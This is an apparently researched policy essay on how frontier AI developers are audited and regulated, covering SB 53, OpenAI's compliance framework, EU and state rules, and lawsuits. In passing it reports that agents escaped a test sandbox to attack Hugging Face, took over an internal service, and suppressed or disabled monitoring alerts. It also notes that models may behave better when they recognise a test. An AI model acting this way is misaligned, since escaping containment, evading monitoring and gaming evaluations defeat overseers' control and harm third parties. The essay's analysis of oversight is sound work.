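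Financial auditing is less reassuring about who pays, because companies also pay their financial auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such non-audit work and made a board committee, rather than management, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also required lead audit partners to rotate every five years. AI developers could copy all of these rules. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction by sending Transluce's full findings to a board committee.

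AI evaluation differs from financial auditing in other ways. An auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but nobody holds an independent record of how likely a model is to help with a biological weapon. Accountants also have decades of experience with their rules, while tests for AI can become obsolete within months. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem auditors don't face when they count stock.

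A financial audit mostly concerns what has already happened, but an evaluator of AI often has to judge what might happen after a release, when customers and criminals try things that the testers never thought of. This difference matters least for compliance audits. An auditor can check records to find out whether staff ran a test on 3 May or who approved an exception, much as an accountant would.

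### Audit standards and licensed auditors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to build the standards and tools that outside audits of AI developers would need. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Labelling audits by level would help readers who now see only that a company "worked with independent experts". Few current evaluations would qualify for the highest level. After completing METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers acknowledged that their practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

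Evaluators are also setting standards for their own working conditions. Transluce plans to document the terms of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator used the same format, readers could quickly see which ones had spoken freely to staff.

Some technical tools could reduce the need for trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving AVERI that evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. The evaluation ran only after both sides had approved it, and they agreed in advance who would receive the result. But some of Google's proprietary code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the right software. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The pilot shows that the method can work with a modest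 amount of computing, but an evaluator would still have to trust Google for part of the proof.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system they call regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk. It would license and supervise private bodies that compete to develop the technical methods for achieving those outcomes. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed body, so they could no longer write their own rules.

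Licensing outside bodies to evaluate developers would let technical specialists update the methods without waiting for a legislature. But developers might choose whichever body is easiest to satisfy. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the firms that rated them. The government would have to check the licensed bodies' results and withdraw licences from lenient ones, which requires some of the expertise that regulators are short of.

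Gallagher objects to relying on audits alone because an audit against weak rules certifies very little. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with it, and a customer might take that as evidence that Anthropic's models were safe.

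An audit against weak rules can still establish whether a company told the truth about what it did. Such an audit would have some value when applied to a company like xAI, which released a model that exceeded the company's own published limit. It becomes less useful as companies learn to write rules too weak to violate.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher largely agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't think the companies should either. A standards body could start with rules that don't depend on unsettled science, such as requiring developers to keep every failed run and let the auditor choose which staff to interview.

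## What the law requires and how it is enforced

No standards body has that kind of power over frontier developers yet, so the laws now in force start from the frameworks that companies wrote themselves. A legislature can make a voluntary framework binding by requiring each company to publish one, follow it and tell the truth about it, and by letting a public official seek a fine if the company doesn't. The company still decides most of the content. California passed the first law of this kind, and Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union specifies more of what a framework must contain.

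### California's SB 53, duty by duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which are those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with no product would be exempt from those duties, however capable its model was.

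A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

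The developer must also "comply with" the framework, which makes the company's policy a legal duty. A developer that promised in its framework to test for hacking skills and skipped the test would break state law, even though no statute mentions that test.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after a three-week delay. This would have been hard to defend had the law applied then, although SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

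The public gets no such report on a model that only the developer's staff use. Instead, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

Developers have 15 days to tell the same office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are confidential too, though the office must publish anonymised information about them each year from January 2027.

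The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so one that skipped its transparency report would break the law without risking this fine.

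### Two policies, one of them binding

SB 53 sets no minimum for testing hours or anything else, so every precise promise a developer makes adds legal risk that its lawyers will notice. A developer that promises at least 200 hours of testing for each model can be fined for running 190, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" probably can't be fined for running 20.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, contains several promises that would be hard to break. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which does not require it to consult anyone. It makes a firmer promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the company decides what is acceptable, and whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment".

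OpenAI keeps its better-known Preparedness Framework as a separate policy, which can go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its thin Frontier Compliance Framework. At both companies, the policy that most people read and argue about isn't the one written for California to enforce.

The timing of OpenAI's separate document looks convenient. OpenAI published it in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by departing from the Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But the EU also expects a document of this kind, so OpenAI had another reason to write one. Whatever the motive, a similar departure from the Preparedness Framework would now be harder to punish under SB 53.

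A decent argument for keeping two documents is that the company would cut commitments from an ambitious policy if every sentence could lead to a fine. A separate voluntary policy lets it set research goals it might miss and try methods that might not work. The argument is much less convincing for a safeguard the company already applies, because moving it into the binding document would burden the company very little unless it wants to be free to drop the safeguard.

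SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening even the binding document. On a literal reading, a developer could loosen a clause on 1 June, release a model under the looser clause on 2 June, and disclose the change publicly on 30 June. The ban on misleading statements might apply to the worst cases. Gallagher lists the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments as one of three gaps in the current laws, along with poor minimum standards and no independent verification.

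### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time based on the compliance document. The group argued that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, as reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The document names four categories of risk and sorts models into tiers from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tier for any of them.

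OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the compliance document describes how those practices align with specific legal requirements.

OpenAI did not expressly promise to publish a risk tier for every model, so its promise is weaker than the allegation suggests. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarise its assessments under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the compliance document, it owed the public a summary. If it made no such assessment, it apparently didn't follow the document.

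How much the omission matters depends on the category.

| Risk in the compliance document | Tiers defined there | Nearest equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | "Critical", which closely matches tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Levels for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None; the approach is "exploratory" | None |
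| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | AI self-improvement only |

For cyberattacks, the complaint is largely about labels. OpenAI had announced that Astra was Critical, and a reader with both documents could work out that this meant tier 3. For manipulation, OpenAI had no tier to publish. The allegation is strongest on loss of control, where the Preparedness Framework offers no full substitute and where OpenAI had just had its worst failure. Even a short statement that Astra was in tier 2, with the reasons, would have given the public information that wasn't in the system card.

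The Midas Project can't ask a court to settle the question, because only the California Attorney General can seek the penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. But the cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack rather than the missing tiers. So the suit may never produce a ruling on what a company owes the public when it writes its own tiers.

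### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois's version is SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law would build on all three states' measures.

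The EU's AI Act legally requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds both.

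| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main size test | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
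| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code names four risks that a developer must consider. OpenAI's compliance document covers the same four, which is why it includes harmful manipulation and the Preparedness Framework does not. The Code also expects companies to define risk tiers and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. Because OpenAI used one document for both jurisdictions, California can now enforce a list drawn up in Brussels. The incentive to write a lenient rule is smaller in Europe, but it remains because the Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

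### China's rules

China relies more on checks before launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A technical standard sets numerical thresholds, such as that a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse. Developers therefore can't choose their own pass mark, but much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and other harmful output. The measures don't apply to research systems that a company hasn't offered to the public. A national governance framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance and carries no fines.

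### What a fine costs

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company takes in every ten and a half minutes at that rate. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of the four risk categories as a separate violation for each of the three models, the maximum would be $12 million, or about two hours of revenue.

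Complying with the law could cost a developer more than the penalty for breaking it. If waiting a week to finish an assessment cost OpenAI 2% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $19 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the penalty. The original bill would have narrowed this gap somewhat, but late amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

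The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover, 1,500 times California's maximum. OpenAI's limit would be lower for a while, because the company has grown very quickly and the Commission uses turnover from the preceding financial year.

Penalties under California's older consumer law could also exceed those under SB 53. The usual maximum is $2,500 per violation, but a court may count every misleading message as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation. Because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, how a court counts violations could affect the total penalty far more than the amount per violation.

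### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the July break-in

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third involves harm on the law's catastrophic scale, such as more than 50 deaths. The attack on Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

The remaining definition comes closer to covering the incident. It applies to a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking, not deception of its own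 staff. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that deception took place and that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

A discovery that OpenAI reported in October fits the definition better. According to the lawsuit, agents that its staff were already using had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

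Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September, Pho reported, he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 53 gives the state hardly any reports of such near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to report because the regulator learns of the danger before anyone dies.

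### A broken promise as deception

Because SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, officials turned to laws much older than frontier AI. In August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have violated consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). That month Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

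The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A company that says it monitors all its tests when it doesn't could therefore break federal law, even if no statute requires the monitoring. The agency has applied this reasoning to privacy policies for years.

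The FTC generally presumes that a company's express claims matter to customers. A developer could object that almost nobody chooses a chatbot because of its safety framework, but a business that gives a model access to its source code may well care how the developer contains the model. Vague promises would be a greater obstacle, because a statement like "We may consider additional safeguards" is hard to prove false. The deception theory therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, just as SB 53 does. Its clear advantage is that it can apply to any public promise, including those in the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy. It might also give the White House Accord some legal weight if a company publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't.

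The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It seeks an order instead, and the company faces large penalties if it violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. If the current inquiry follows that pattern, it could take years to produce a large penalty.

In California's lawsuit, Bonta uses the deception theory, alleging that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while running dangerous tests without proper oversight. He also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, a legal category for activities that endanger the community. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so if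 it succeeds, a developer that had promised nothing could still be liable for a reckless test.

The state adds in its complaint that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A court hasn't tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Its claim about other labs is a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception.

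### The European Commission's planned investigations

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026 into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests.

The Commission may struggle to show that the AI Act applied. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the escapes. Their argument is stronger for the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said Sol also took part, and it released GPT-5.6 the same month. Timing is also a problem, because the attack took place in July and the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August.

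An investigation could be worthwhile even without a fine. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, so it would not have to rely on the selective disclosure that California complains about. The investigation could also establish whether the research exclusion covers an experiment that breaks into someone else's computers. If so, European lawmakers will know they need to change the exclusion.

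### "Trust but verify"

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California trusts companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. Lawmakers can later use that evidence to write better rules.

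Anthropic has had to reword its own thresholds repeatedly, and a legislature that had copied the 2023 version into law would have had trouble keeping up. But publishing system cards on time doesn't depend on unsettled science, and SB 53 now requires it.

California's law relies much more on trust than on verification. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties. The state receives the company's own summaries and has to sue or issue subpoenas to get the underlying records. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents, and meaningful verification depends on both.

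Gallagher would prefer substantive standards drafted by technical experts outside the companies. The July incident supports both sides. Legislators in 2025 were unlikely to have written a rule about agents that use a package-fetching service to reach the internet, but a general duty to contain dangerous tests and report any escape would have applied even if no one had foreseen the details.

A legislature could also specify what a company's commitments must contain and let the company choose the numbers. For each severe risk, it might require the company to name a test, set a threshold before testing begins, and state how it will respond if the threshold is crossed. A company could still choose a lenient threshold, but it would have to do so publicly, and a regulator could compare that threshold with its rivals'. This would remove much of the legal advantage that companies still have under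 SB 53 when they write "as appropriate".

### What companies asked for

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law included a narrower version, which lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry as a whole.

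A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

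This would be an improvement, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not have covered the agents' takeover of a service inside OpenAI a week earlier, because no third party was involved, even though that is the kind of warning a regulator would most want to hear about. The request also came after OpenAI had suffered bad publicity from disclosing, so the new duty would mostly affect future incidents and competitors that had kept quiet. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, but its definition of an incident deserves scrutiny.

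Anthropic has been more supportive of regulation, but not consistently. In 2024 it asked California to narrow the state's power under SB 1047 to act before harm occurred, and to let companies decide what their safety plans contain. It endorsed SB 53, which largely took that approach, and then wrote a thin document to comply with it. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

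Anthropic's federal proposal from that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York require. The Decoder reports that the evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning them would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Under the proposal, the government could block risky models, and Congress would override state laws only with rules at least as strict. By contrast, Gallagher points out that the White House's March 2026 recommendations called for overriding state AI laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

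In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. The last two go well beyond anything in force in California, New York or the EU. If they became law, they would cost Anthropic money, but they would also bind its rivals, and a speed limit tends to favor whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

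A company commits itself to little by proposing a law that Congress has no quick way to pass. Anthropic and OpenAI could make a stronger commitment on their own. Anthropic could designate its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under SB 53, and OpenAI could do the same with its Preparedness Framework. California could then fine them for breaking the promises they advertise.
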